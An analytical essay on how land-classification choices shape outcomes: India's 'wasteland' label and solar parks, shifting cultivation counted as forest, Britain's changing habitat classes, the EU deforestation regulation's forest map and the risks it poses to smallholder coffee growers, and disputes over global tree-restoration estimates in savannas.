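The foresters' category of "waste" came from British colonial surveys. De Hoop and Arora (2017), in *Material meanings*, trace the term to the Permanent Settlement, a land revenue reform of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Colonial administrators argued over what it covered, and it took on several meanings as they applied it to different soils, waters and ways of life. In an article for LSE (2013), Jennifer Baka traces the idea to the philosopher John Locke, who used "wasteland" for any land that was not privately owned and argued that private owners would get far more out of it.

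Baka argues in the LSE article that "wasteland" is a malleable category, which Indian governments have repeatedly redefined to suit their policies. One biofuel policy was meant for wastelands but had no definition of them or method for finding them. Baka's *Do Wastelands Exist?* examines that programme and an earlier one that planted trees for fuel, both of which aimed to bring energy to villages. She says that both failed because officials overlooked how people were already using the land, and that some villagers lost land, fuel and work.

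Solar power has made the classification of land matter more. Rajasthan allotted about 44,247 hectares for solar parks between 2023 and 2025, according to the news site Scroll. *The companies are powerful, people are weak* (Shokrgozar and Girard, 2024) draws on 73 interviews there with officials, developers, herders, farmers and others. The state government advertised vast areas of "barren/uncultivable" land in its 2019 solar policy. The policy's list of stakeholders included power producers and state utilities but not the people with customary rights to use the land, mostly farmers who also keep animals. When the researchers asked about conflicts over land, officials and developers often talked about the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird. One entrepreneur said there was 50 to 100 times as much land as the industry needed.

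A dispute in the neighbouring state of Gujarat shows how the wasteland category can work in practice. The Charanka solar park covers 2,180 hectares, of which more than 1,000 were officially wasteland, although IDR (2023), an Indian development journal, reports that Rabari herders had historically used the area. Villagers complained that solar parks were taking their grassland. An official of the state power company told Hemalatha (2019), a journalist, that this was untrue of Charanka. He said that the revenue records divided government land into wasteland and grassland, and that the company had taken only wasteland. Both sides could have been right, because the villagers were describing what grew on the land and who used it, and the official was going by its classification in the records.

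The label is seldom the only cause of such losses, though it adds an official reason to think that nobody will lose anything. *Tracking the sun*, a study of the solar parks at Charanka and Kurnool, lists "wasteland categorizations" beside land-acquisition laws and changes to land titles as means of taking land from small farmers. Herders also suffer when the pasture they lose is classed as something else. At the Pavagada solar park in southern India, WRI India's *Just transition insights from India's 2050 MW Pavagada Solar Park* (2024) found 39% of pastoralists and 20% of farm labourers unemployed after the park was built, but these figures don't separate the effect of a land category from the effect of losing the land.

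People sometimes overturn such decisions. Singh (2025), in *An Uncertain Victory*, reports that protests in Rajasthan persuaded the authorities to move a 600-megawatt solar project away from an *oran*, a sacred grove that villagers look after and use in common. A Supreme Court judgment of December 2024 then left it unclear whether communities or the government should have custody of such groves.

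The national government has also begun to use different words. In August 2026, at a UN conference on desertification in Mongolia, it launched its first guide to grasslands and other open ecosystems (Hindustan Times, *India launches grasslands, open natural ecosystems guide at Mongolia UN event*, 2026). According to *India finally gives its 'wastelands' a name and a future* (Pathak and Subba, 2026), the guide treats savannas, deserts, scrub and ravines as ecosystems in their own right, not as future forest. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, recalled growing up in Rajasthan among grazing lands that outsiders dismissed as waste. The guide can't by itself amend the revenue records, which the official at Charanka relied on.

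### Farms that count as forest

In the hills of Meghalaya, in north-east India, official maps have classed some land used for shifting cultivation, known there as *jhum*, as "forest" and some as "wasteland". Farmers clear and burn a patch of hillside, grow rice, maize and vegetables on it for about two years, and then let the vegetation grow back while they farm elsewhere. Over the years a plot can be bare earth, crops, scrub and young woodland in turn, all as part of the same farming cycle.

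Kurien, Lele and Nagendra (2019), in *Farms or Forests?*, mapped the district of West Garo Hills with this cycle in mind. Kurien stayed in the area from November 2013 to May 2014 and walked the land with villagers to learn what each stage looked like. The team combined satellite images from two seasons, after the harvest and after the spring burning, since a single image can easily confuse a field in use with one that farmers have just left. They found that:

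- shifting cultivation, including its fallows, covered 39% of the district;
- plantations of cashew, areca palm and rubber covered 30%;
- old-growth forest covered 9.7%.

For the same period, the government's Forest Survey of India reported that 79% of the district was forest. The figure was still 77.79% in the survey's 2019 report, according to Mongabay India's *Shifting cultivation most extensive land use in West Garo Hills* (2020).

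Much of the gap comes from the definition. The Forest Survey counts any land with a tree canopy density above 10% as forest, whatever people use it for, so it includes rubber plantations and old fallows that families mean to clear again. The EU's deforestation rules, by contrast, exclude farmland. But when Kurien and colleagues added plantations and old fallows to the old-growth forest, they reached only 46%. They attribute the rest of the gap largely to mistakes in reading the images. Some younger fallows may also have enough trees to pass the 10% test. If so, the definition explains more of the gap than they suggest.

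Their own map was right about 80% of the time overall, but ground checks confirmed two-thirds of the cases where it showed old-growth forest and only a third of those where it showed old fallow. The 9.7% is therefore a rough figure. The true figure is still very unlikely to be close to 79%, because even if every fallow on the map were really old-growth forest, the total would be only about 30%.

The government's Wastelands Atlas lists land under *jhum* as a kind of wasteland. It recorded only 3% of the district as current *jhum*, while Kurien and colleagues found 18% under active cultivation. The atlas left out fields in their second year of crops, but the researchers calculate that it should still have recorded about three times as much as it did.

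These classes affect arguments about policy. State governments in the region have long tried to replace *jhum* with plantations, partly because they believe it destroys forest. Some of the studies that blame *jhum* for deforestation used maps with no class for it. On such a map, clearing a fallow for the fifth time looks the same as felling old forest for the first time. To tell whether *jhum* is destroying forest, researchers would have to check whether the whole cycle is expanding into land never farmed before. Kurien and colleagues say none of these studies did this.

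They recommend choosing classes according to what people need to know. A map for protecting biodiversity should separate plantations from forest, while a map of stored carbon could reasonably combine them. A map for several purposes needs enough classes for each user to group them differently. Their own scheme follows local usage in classing a fallow as old growth after about 20 years of regrowth. By then, villagers use the same word for it as for old forest, and earlier research had found that its biodiversity comes close to that of old forest.

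### How Britain's classes changed in ten years

A wealthy country with good data and no dispute over farmers' rights can still change its classes for reasons that have little to do with the land. Britain's first complete land-cover map from satellite images dates from 1990, had 25 classes, and was mainly a demonstration that satellites could be used for such mapping. Comber, Fisher and Wadsworth (2002), in *Creating Spatial Information*, report that some people thought the map's advisory group had barely existed, because the scientists had settled the approach before the group formed.

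By the time of the next map, in 2000, Britain had new duties under the UN biodiversity convention, which it had signed at Rio in 1992, and the EU habitats directive, adopted the same year. The government needed figures for a list of "Broad Habitats", and the departments and agencies funding the map wanted it to provide them. A steering group brought the funders together with the scientists. The funders wanted a more detailed list of priority habitats, but the scientists did not believe satellites could detect them. They compromised on Broad Habitats, although the scientists doubted satellites could detect all of those.

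The team then had to identify thousands of patterns of reflected light and group them into habitats, with data from other sources for grassland and bog. The official habitat definitions appeared only in July 2000, so the mappers had to work with their own. Members of the steering group later disagreed about who had made the decisions. Some said they had changed the specification, while others felt they had only approved what the scientists had chosen. Comber and colleagues describe the group's members as producers of the data and potential users with policy duties, which would not include a hill farmer.

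The makers of the 2000 map chose to make a better product rather than strictly repeat the 1990 one. That was reasonable, but it made change hard to measure, and the shared name "Land Cover Map" encouraged people to compare the two anyway. *Actor Network Theory*, by Comber, Fisher and Wadsworth, gives an example of how much a definition can change the result. In 1990 a team of field surveyors defined bog by its plants, included wet heather moorland, and estimated that Britain had 16,600 km² of bog. The satellite team defined bog by its water and found 4,300 km². Anyone who treated the second figure as an update of the first would conclude that Britain had lost three-quarters of its bog.

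### The case for fixed classes

Britain's difficulty is a good argument for choosing one set of classes and keeping it. A herder who believes that pasture is disappearing can prove it from two maps only if "pasture" means the same thing on both. Fixed definitions also restrain officials. If Indian law had defined "wasteland" precisely and publicly, governments would have found it harder to stretch the term to suit each new programme. Countries also need to use the same definition of forest before anyone can add up the world's total or compare one country's losses with another's.

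In 2006 Martin Herold, a specialist in mapping land from satellites, and several colleagues proposed making the UN's Land Cover Classification System a formal international standard. A shared standard would give map-makers a common language and let them exchange data without misunderstanding.

Critics replied that a standard reflects a compromise among the people who write it, in this case a fairly small group of specialists in UN and European projects. They thought some of its boundaries were crude. Woodland changed from "open" to "closed" at exactly 65% canopy cover, only height separated trees from shrubs, and palms and bamboos had to count as trees. They also doubted that a standard would stay fixed. The international soil classification was revised from 26 main groups in 1974 to 28 in 1988, and many countries kept using their own. A land-cover standard also can't determine how land is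 used, because a pasture may be the village football pitch at weekends. The critics preferred to let each map-maker choose suitable classes and to develop ways to translate between them.

Old records can be translated into new classes only if the map-makers recorded enough detail. Britain's field surveyors had been listing the plants they found since 1978, so when the government asked for Broad Habitats, researchers could sort the old lists into the new classes. In 1998, to save time, the surveyors began recording only changes from one Broad Habitat to another in the uplands. Comber and colleagues regret this because it ties future surveys to the same classes. Keeping the original observations seems the best way to get most of the benefit of fixed classes without being stuck with them, but it costs more, and a plant list still doesn't record whose sheep graze the land.

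A fixed national scheme can suit local people better than the Indian cases might suggest. *Representation In Remote Sensing Classifications Of Aboriginal Landscape Descriptions* (Simms, 2010) compared landscape terms used by the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people of North America, with two official schemes. The US National Land Cover Database scheme fitted their descriptions better than the Atlas of Canada scheme, particularly for bare soil, types of forest and wetlands. Simms attributes the better fit to the US scheme's simplicity, since it has no categories tied to a particular climate or region. The result counts against the idea that official classes are always foreign to the people who live on the land, or that more detailed classes are always fairer.

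But matching two groups' terms is easier than getting their maps to agree. The foresters and villagers at Kumbhalgarh had words for forest that a dictionary would have paired, and their disagreement appeared only when they looked at photographs of particular places. To find out whether the American scheme suits the Anishinaabe, someone would have to repeat Robbins's experiment with them, labelling the same sites with both sets of terms and comparing the two maps.

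## Which mistakes a forest map is built to avoid

Even when a law defines forest precisely, map-makers will find land that may or may not fit the definition, and they have to decide whether to lean towards calling it forest. The European Commission faced this problem when it made a global forest map to accompany the EU's deforestation regulation (EUDR). The map contains both false forest (other land marked as forest) and missed forest, and one error is much more common than the other.

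### The law and its definition of forest

The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, along with products made from them. A company that sells any of these in the EU must show that nobody cleared forest after 31 December 2020 to produce it and that the producers obeyed their own country's laws. It must also file a due diligence statement that includes the coordinates of the land. *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test* (Mercer, 2026) reports that, after two postponements, the rules are due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most smaller ones from 30 June 2027. The 2026 date can also affect small growers outside Europe, because large buyers may ask them for records.

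The law responds to the serious problem of deforestation. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that crops and cattle cause 86% of global deforestation, and that pasture, oil palm, soy, rubber and tree crops such as cocoa and coffee account for over half. If European buyers refuse goods from newly cleared land, clearing forest should become less profitable. Nobody can yet measure how much forest this will save. Growers may sell the same goods in other markets or switch to crops the law does not cover.

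Under the regulation, forest is land of more than 0.5 hectares with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy over more than 10% of the ground. Land with younger trees also counts if they can reach those thresholds. Land mainly under agricultural or urban use does not count, even if its trees meet the thresholds, and the law treats agroforestry as agricultural use.

Satellites can measure a wood's area, canopy and, less precisely, height, but not how the land is used. A cocoa grove under tall shade trees can therefore meet all three physical criteria and still not be forest. Official definitions also differ on some crops, such as rubber: the FAO counts a rubber plantation as forest because its owner can eventually harvest the wood, while the EU regulation counts it as farmland.

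### How the Commission built its map

The map, GFC2020 (Global Forest Cover 2020), marks every 10-metre square of land in the world as forest or not forest. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, made it by combining 35 existing datasets, some of them products of machine learning, using a long list of "and", "or" and "not" rules. It did not train a new model on labelled images, so the value judgements are mostly in the rules and the choice of datasets.

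The first step collects all the land that might be forest, and land left out here can't be added later. It favours inclusion, since a pixel goes in if any one of several maps shows trees there, even if the others don't. The makers started with the European Space Agency's WorldCover map for 2020, which supplied 4,282 million hectares, and the other maps raised the total to 5,088 million. They also added about 32 million hectares where logging or fire had left no standing trees but they expected the forest to grow back.

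The second step subtracts tree-covered land that does not meet the definition. It removes 578 million hectares:

| Reason for removal | Area removed (million hectares) |
|---|---|
| Cropland, including tree plantations | 184.2 |
| Forest cleared by the end of 2020 | 173.6 |
| Towns, water, mines and other land | 134.7 |
| Trees under 5 metres | 83.0 |
| Agroforestry | 2.5 |

Agroforestry makes up only 0.4% of the total, partly because the agroforestry rule comes after the rules for height, clearing and cropland and is counted only for pixels they have not already removed. The rule is also narrow. It removes a pixel only if a 2015 map marks the place as potential agroforestry and satellites have also recorded a loss or disturbance of trees there, in an area where farming drives deforestation. It misses a farm whose shade trees have stood undisturbed for decades. The cropland step also has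 a rule for coffee areas, but it applies only where the canopy is under 5 metres. An old coffee plot under tall trees can therefore stay on the map as forest, unless another dataset records it as a farm.

The third step removes patches of forest smaller than 0.5 hectares, as the definition requires. It also fills in gaps smaller than 0.5 hectares inside larger forests. It therefore labels a family's quarter-hectare coffee garden in the middle of a wood as forest, even if the previous step had correctly excluded it.

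Several of the rules contain thresholds that the makers had to choose. One of the first-step datasets estimates tree cover across the tropics. For the map's second version, the makers lowered the cover they required from 80% to 50%, partly because users said the map was missing open, dry forests. One of the second-step datasets gives the probability that a place is a palm plantation, and the makers removed land only where that probability was at least 70%. If we assume that any land that isn't palm plantation is forest, they kept land as forest whenever the probability of forest was above 30%. By the threshold rule, this would suit someone who thought missed forest a little more than twice as bad as false forest. The makers may have chosen 70% for other reasons, such as noise in the data, but the threshold has the same effect.

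### What the accuracy figures measure

*Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* (Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025) tested the second version of the map against 21,752 sample sites. Thirteen experts, most of them from the Joint Research Centre, studied very detailed images and labelled each site as forest or not forest. A second group then rechecked about 4,000 sites, including all those where the first group was unsure. The two groups agreed on 92.8% of the rechecked sites.

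The results, weighted to represent the world's land, were:

| Share of land (%) | Not forest by expert label | Forest by expert label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped as not forest | 64.0 | 2.5 | 66.4 |
| Mapped as forest | 6.0 | 27.5 | 33.6 |
| Total | 70.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |

(Some rows and columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The map matches the experts' classification on 91.5% of the land (64.0 + 27.5). The false-forest rate, the share of mapped forest that is not forest, is 18% (6.0/33.6). The missed-forest rate, the share of real forest that the map leaves out, is about 8% (2.5/30.0). The map therefore has 2.4 hectares of false forest for every hectare of missed forest.

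The map shows 4,562 million hectares of forest, so an 18% error is about 820 million hectares, an area larger than Australia. Farms account for only part of it. Many errors are in dry, open landscapes such as the Brazilian Cerrado, where even experts struggle to tell whether scattered low trees meet the definition of forest.

### What a farmer would want to know

A coffee grower needs to know how likely the map is to mark an existing farm as forest, and none of these figures measures that. The 18% is the share of land mapped as forest that is actually something else, whereas the grower needs the share of farms that are mapped as forest.

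According to the same table, the map marks 6.0 of the 70.0 points of non-forest land as forest, or 8.6%. But most non-forest land looks nothing like a shaded coffee plot. It includes deserts, wheat fields and ice, and the map was right about 98% of the sample sites that had no trees or shrubs. It did worse on sites that resemble forest. Bourgoin and colleagues found that it marked as forest about 20% of the sites with farm trees and 43% of the sites on non-forest land surrounded by forest. The second figure should concern people who farm at the edge of a forest, although these are simple counts of sample sites, not estimates for the whole world.

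The test may also miss some of the errors that matter most to growers. The experts worked mainly from images taken from above, with street-level photographs where available. If shaded coffee looked like forest to them too, the test counted the map as correct.

Comparing the map with one made on the ground avoids this problem. Van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond imperfect maps*, did this for Indonesia. They took a national land map that had separate classes for several kinds of agroforestry, drawn with extensive checks in the field, and laid the Commission's map over it. The results for tree crops were:

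| Land use in 2010 | Share that the Commission's map shows as forest in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Rubber agroforest | 65% |
| Other agroforest, including coffee and cocoa | 59% |
| All agroforest | 63% |
| Rubber grown alone | 50% |
| Other tree crops grown alone, including oil palm | 18% |

Altogether, 18.7 million hectares of tree crops appeared as forest, about 16% of all the forest that the Commission's map showed in Indonesia.

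The 63% figure has several limitations. Van Noordwijk and colleagues cite the first version of the Commission's map, and its makers say the second version mislabels cocoa and coffee as forest less often. The land data describe 2010, so some farmers may have abandoned their plots by 2020 and let them become real forest. The national map has errors of its own, and the comparison gives no margin of error. Nearly three-quarters of the agroforest was rubber, so the 59% figure is closer to a coffee grower's risk.

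Evidence from other places is mixed. In an August 2025 comment on the paper by Bourgoin and colleagues, van Noordwijk said that studies of Cameroon, Ivory Coast and Peru, then awaiting publication, had also found errors of around 60% on plots known to produce these crops. Lippe's initial results for coffee plots in Mexico also suggest a high error rate. But when the makers compared their second version with a satellite map of likely cocoa in Ivory Coast and Ghana, only 6% of the cocoa appeared as forest. The figure for rubber was 31%. The low cocoa figure is reassuring for farms in full sun, but satellite maps of cocoa tend to miss the shaded farms that are hardest to see. The risk for shaded crops is probably several times the general 8.6%, though nobody knows the exact figure for the map as a whole.

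Shifting cultivation causes similar confusion. The regulation treats fallow land as farmland, but in the moist tropics the map's makers excluded regrowth from forest only if it was under five years old. Older fallows can therefore count as forest, as many did on the official maps of Meghalaya.

A coffee plot that the map marks as forest may still be an old farm. Suppose there are 1,000 shaded plots, and farmers cleared forest for 20 of them after 2020. If the map misses 8% of real forest, it will flag about 18 of those 20. If it also marks 63% of the other 980 as forest, it will flag about 617 old farms, and fewer than 3% of the flagged plots will be on newly cleared land. Even if it wrongly marked only 20% of the old farms, that share would be about 8%. The map would catch nearly all the recent clearing, but an importer who treated every flag as proof of it would be wrong more than nine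 times out of ten.

### Ten farms in one shipment

A shipment of coffee usually contains beans from many farms, and under the regulation a single plot on newly cleared land is enough to make the whole shipment illegal. Van Noordwijk and colleagues work out what this means for a shipment from ten plots, each with an 85% chance of being correct on the map. The chance that the map is right about all ten is 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.197. The chance of at least one error is therefore

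1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.803

or about 80%. A single due diligence statement can list up to a thousand locations. With that many, a map that was right about each plot 99.5% of the time would still have a 99% chance of making at least one mistake.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one farm doesn't change the chance of a mistake about the next. But neighbours often grow the same crop under the same kind of trees, so the map will tend to be right about all of them or wrong about all of them. If it were always right or wrong about all ten together, the chance of at least one error would be 15%. The true figure for ten neighbours is probably between 15% and 80%.

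The calculation also assumes that every error counts against the farmers. This is correct if all ten plots are old farms, because the only way to map an old farm wrongly is to show it as forest. In that case, the 85% has to be the map's accuracy for that kind of farm. The chance of at least one error would be 59% with the 8.6% error rate for all non-forest land, and 89% with the 20% rate for farm trees. If some plots were on newly cleared land, an error could instead help the seller by hiding the clearing.

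Small farms are the most exposed when a map shows forest where there is none. About 90% of the world's coffee comes from smallholders with plots of under 4 hectares, according to the European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025). An importer could fill a container from one big estate instead of many small farms. The estate covers more pixels than a small farm, so it may well contain a patch of false forest too, but the importer would have only one owner to ask for documents.

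### Why the makers accept more false forest

According to van Noordwijk and colleagues, Colditz and colleagues thought the map should be designed mainly to keep out goods from newly cleared land, even though this raised the risk of shutting out farmers who had obeyed the rules. Goods from cleared land get through when the map fails to show a forest, so limiting that error took priority.

The accuracy figures fit this account but don't prove it. Satellites detect trees much more easily than farming, so a map made this way would probably show too much forest whatever its makers intended. The makers also tried to reduce the amount of land wrongly mapped as forest, which was the whole purpose of the second step. And the pattern does not hold in Oceania, where the map misses 25% of the forest, while only 13% of the land it shows as forest is something else.

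There is a good argument for leaning towards false forest in a screening map. Someone can check a farm wrongly marked as forest and correct the mistake, but nobody has a reason to check a forest that the map misses, so coffee from land cleared last year may go through unnoticed. Bourgoin and colleagues make roughly this argument. They expect importers with better local data to usually discover false forest, whereas missed forest "could be a major concern for operators", the companies that have to comply. They added the passage after an anonymous referee asked whether they should explain the benefit of a cautious approach.

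The passage mentions two problems, extra checks and overlooked risks, and presents both as problems for the companies. It does not mention a farmer who loses a buyer, or people who live in or near a forest that the map has missed. Those people could lose the forest to a plantation whose produce then enters the EU without difficulty. Both kinds of error can harm people, so a map that wrongly labels less land as forest would not automatically be fairer.

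How bad false forest is for a farmer depends on what happens after the map raises a doubt. Suppose it costs k to check a plot, the farmer loses L if the sale falls through, and r is the chance that other evidence clears the plot in time. The expected cost of a false-forest error is then

k + (1 − r) × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 5, L is 100, and missing a forest causes a loss of 40 on the same scale. If evidence clears 95% of wrongly marked plots, the average loss from wrongly marking a plot as forest is 10. If buyers often give up and only half the plots are cleared, that loss rises to 55. By the threshold rule, the map-maker should show land as forest when its probability of being forest is at least 0.2 in the first case, but only when it is at least 0.58 in the second. The argument for a cautious map is therefore good if the later checks work, but much weaker if buyers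 often give up.

### Whether other evidence can clear a farmer

The Commission's reply to worried growers is that the map alone does not determine whether a plot is legal. *Global Forest Maps for the Year 2020 to Support the EU Regulation* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025) describes the map as optional and not legally binding, and companies may use other maps. A plot that overlaps with mapped forest may still be legal, and one outside it may be illegal.

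Many other kinds of evidence can show that a plot was already a farm in 2020. Van Noordwijk and colleagues suggest looking at the land, at what local people say about it and at what they have done there. For example, a rubber tree takes 4.5 to 8.5 years to grow thick enough to tap, so a tree that was ready to tap in early 2025 must have been in the ground before the cut-off date. Neighbours may remember who planted the coffee, or their local word for that kind of plot may mean a farm under trees. Old tax receipts and sales records can also help.

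In September 2025 the Belgian and French authorities that enforce the law rehearsed an inspection with a Belgian coffee company. They examined four real shipments, from Brazil, Honduras, Uganda and Vietnam, and asked for documents as they would in a real inspection. They said that the Commission's map offers useful information but is not proof, which supports the Commission's reply.

Honduras was the hardest test, since about 90% of its coffee grows in agroforestry systems. Ten of the 15 Honduran plots did not appear on the country's map of coffee farms. For one plot, a 2018 national map showed coffee and a 2024 map showed forest, while the coffee map showed no coffee. The two land-use maps had used different methods, so the difference did not mean the land had changed. The authorities asked the company for evidence other than maps. The European Forest Institute, which organised the rehearsal,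 lists farm records, land documents, management plans, certification audits or geotagged photographs showing the age of the coffee trees as possible evidence.

So the authorities were willing to consider evidence other than the map, but someone still had to find it. They expected documents on the day they asked for them, while the company explained that many were still in the countries where the coffee grew. Smallholders often have no written records, especially where they hold land by custom. Checking that producers had obeyed local laws was easiest in Brazil, which has public databases of farm boundaries, protected areas and Indigenous land. A grower's chance of being cleared therefore depends partly on how well the government keeps its records.

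The rehearsal probably shows the system at its best, because the company had volunteered, already had a working process for checking its suppliers, and had several months to take part. A small importer with one doubtful farm on its list may find it cheaper to buy from somebody else.

The European Forest Institute reports that many companies further down the supply chain were highly averse to risk and often tried to repeat every check, although the law let them rely largely on the first importer's work. This suggests that buyers will be more cautious than the law requires, but it does not show that they will stop buying from small farmers. The law may also benefit some growers. *EUDR is Accelerating Farm Modernization, But Threats to Smallholders Remain* (Weiss, 2026) reports that it has sped up the spread of digital tracing among coffee producers in Honduras, though concerns about access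 and data remain.

Lippe and Reymondin's prediction that buyers would abandon smallholders remains plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by comparing neighbouring farms that grow the same shaded coffee, only some of which are mapped as forest. If buyers dropped the farms mapped as forest more often once the law applied, the map would be the likely reason.

### Correcting the map

The Commission has revised the map twice. The second version, dated December 2024, used new data on tree height and land use. The third and latest version is dated 28 November 2025. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third version is more accurate than the second. Its total forest area is also very close to the FAO's figure for 2020, which the second version exceeded by 9.5%.

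The better total suggests that the map now mislabels less land as forest, which is good for farmers in general. But a map can have the right total and still be wrong about many farms. If it counts 100 hectares of coffee as forest and misses 100 hectares of forest elsewhere, the errors cancel out in the total, but the coffee growers' land is still mapped as forest.

In the comment on the second version, van Noordwijk asked for a more direct test, which would count how many plots known to have produced coffee, cocoa or rubber before 2020 appear on the map as non-forest. Bourgoin and colleagues replied that a global map should be judged by global statistics, and that no worldwide collection of such plots exists. They agreed that the test would be interesting, but said that researchers seldom publish the locations of individual farms. Growers may also have good reasons to keep their coordinates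 private. However, importers are now collecting the coordinates of many farms, and they could publish the error rates for each crop and region without revealing where any one farm is.

Better crop maps would also help, and the makers hope to use new satellite maps of cocoa, coffee, rubber and oil palm in later versions. Van Noordwijk and colleagues would like local institutions to map the areas that farmers had converted before 2021, which would leave coffee growers in those areas with much less to prove.

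## How habitats are defined and scored

Habitat maps often depend on a judgement about what a place ought to be. A visit to a coffee plot can show whether it was a farm in 2020, but not whether it ought to be a forest. Before anyone can call a place damaged, someone has to choose a reference state to compare it with. If a builder may destroy one habitat and create another in exchange, someone also has to decide how much each is worth.

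### A map of where trees could grow

In *The global tree restoration potential*, Bastin, Finegold and colleagues (2019) estimated how much tree cover the Earth could support if people left it alone. They took their reference state from protected areas, where they expected human activity to have had the least effect. They used images to measure tree cover at 78,774 places in these areas and paired the results with ten maps of soil and climate. They then used these data to train a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the examples by a series of questions, such as whether yearly rainfall exceeds a certain amount.

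The trained model predicted tree cover for the rest of the world's land from its soil and climate. The room for new trees is then a subtraction:

room for new trees = predicted tree cover − existing tree cover

Bastin and colleagues' model predicted 4.4 billion hectares of canopy, 1.6 billion more than the 2.8 billion that already existed. They then removed cropland and towns, but not grazing land, which left 0.9 billion hectares. They estimated that trees there could eventually store 205 gigatonnes of carbon. More than half of the area was in six countries, led by Russia, the United States and Canada.

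The model explained about 71% of the variation in tree cover across protected places left out of its training, so it predicts tree cover in nature reserves fairly well. The test can't show that land outside the reserves ought to look like the land inside them.

### The objection from the savannas

Savannas are grasslands with scattered trees. Many get enough rain to support denser woodland, but fires and grazing animals kill the young trees. The model's inputs didn't include fire or grazing, so fire could affect its predictions only through tree cover in the reserves where it burns. Bastin and colleagues acknowledge that some reserves have more trees than expected because they seldom burn. The reference state therefore depends partly on how park managers deal with fire.

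An invented example shows how much the choice of reference state matters. Suppose trees cover 20% of a savanna, and the model predicts 50% from its soil and climate. By the subtraction above, each hectare has room for another 0.3 hectares of canopy. If the reference state is instead a savanna that burns every few years, with 20% tree cover, there is no room for more. If people have put out the fires for decades, so that trees now cover 40%, the same reference state implies that half of that cover should be removed.

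Veldman and 45 other academics made this objection in a 2019 comment in *Science*. They argued that fire and large herbivores had kept tree cover low in savannas for millions of years, so having few trees did not mean the land was damaged. Restoring a savanna more often involves cutting trees and lighting controlled fires than planting. They also thought that Bastin and colleagues had estimated twice the true gain in soil carbon and assigned trees to places where a dark canopy would absorb more sunlight and add to warming. They judged the 205 gigatonnes to be about five times too high overall.

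Measurements from South Africa's Kruger National Park support part of this criticism. Utah State University reports that decades without fire raised tree cover in one savanna by 78% but raised the carbon in the whole ecosystem by only 35%, or about 23 tons per hectare. The researchers concluded that savannas might store less than a tenth of the extra carbon that earlier estimates suggested, though they wanted measurements from more places.

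The critics' reference state is also a choice. Duvall, Butt and Neely (2018) argue in *The Trouble with Savanna and Other Environmental Categories, Especially in Africa* that "savanna" is a social construction that simplifies a varied landscape and carries old ideas about the people who live there. A long history of fire is good evidence that a grassland is not a ruined forest, but someone still has to decide whether that history should count for more than carbon, and which part of it to use as the reference.

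### What "restoration" implies

Bastin and colleagues replied that their analysis estimated where trees "can" exist and never addressed whether any action "should" take place (quoted in Lang, 2019, *The claim that global tree restoration is our most effective climate change solution*). They stood by their figures but changed a sentence in the abstract, which had described tree restoration as "our most effective climate change solution to date", to call it "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions to date".

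The reply has some merit, because a map of what the climate would allow is useful and the original paper did warn that planting must not destroy native grasslands. The map can be read as a conditional of the kind Nagel proposed: if a place had the tree cover of a reserve with similar soil and climate, it would have this many trees.

But the paper's title includes the word "restoration", which implies that something has been lost, and the abstract describes land that would "naturally" support woodland and forest. Both words are evaluative as well as descriptive. A government official who reads that a country has 50 million hectares of "restoration potential" may reasonably take it as a recommendation. Bastin and colleagues encouraged this use when they compared their results with the areas that 48 countries had promised to restore, and proposed the map as a benchmark for finding places to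 plant trees.

The dispute was also about who gets to choose the reference state. Sally Archibald, an ecologist at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, told the Mail & Guardian that global discussions of tree planting sidelined the work of local scientists. Alfan Rija of Sokoine University of Agriculture in Tanzania said the researchers who wrote the paper knew little about savanna ecology.

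### How far the definition changes the answer

Six years later, Veldman and Archibald helped make a new map intended to meet the critics' objections, published in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation* (Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues, 2025). The team kept only land that could support at least 60% tree cover, to leave out savannas and open woodland. They also removed land that had burned two or more times between 2002 and 2022, unless it was cropland. Removing existing forest, farms, towns, wetlands and places where trees would add to warming left 195 million hectares, compared with between 678 million and 2,509 million in earlier global maps.

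They then changed the definition to see how the total would respond:

| Tree cover the land must be able to support | Land that burns often | Area for new forest (million hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | Left out | 195 |
| At least 60% | Included | about 242 |
| At least 50% | Left out | about 265 |
| More than 30% | Left out | 845 |
| More than 30% | Included | 1,135 |

The last two rows also use a lower threshold for the amount of plant material. With no change in the trees themselves, the looser definition of forest more than quadruples the area, and including land that burns often brings it to nearly six times the original figure.

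Fesenmyer and colleagues also compared the earlier maps with one another. Four maps of where forest could grow had in common 57% of the land that any of them included. Four maps of where to put new forest, three of them by the same makers, together covered 4,288 million hectares but had only 23 million in common, about half of one per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from old or coarse data, which better satellites can fix. Much of it comes from choices about what to leave out, such as whether to count pasture as available for trees.

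Fesenmyer and colleagues admit that the cautious definition can also exclude land that is naturally forest but burns often because an invasive grass has taken over. Controlling the fires there might bring the trees back. Reforesting their 195 million hectares could offset roughly 5% of the world's yearly emissions from fossil fuels and land-use change, and leaving out suitable land would reduce that benefit. But a planter who follows the loose definition may damage a grassland that took thousands of years to develop, and the people who graze animals there may have to leave.

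### What herders stand to lose

About 500 million pastoralists look after the world's rangelands, according to Down To Earth's *Rangelands finally get a seat at the table* (2026). Rangelands appear in the climate plans of 24 countries, while forests appear in those of 181. Planners looking for empty land often choose rangelands because they have few trees, no crops and no houses, as the ecologist Susanne Vetter explains in The Conversation's *Planting trees in grasslands won't save the planet*. A map that excludes cropland and towns but keeps grazing land will also lead planners to rangelands.

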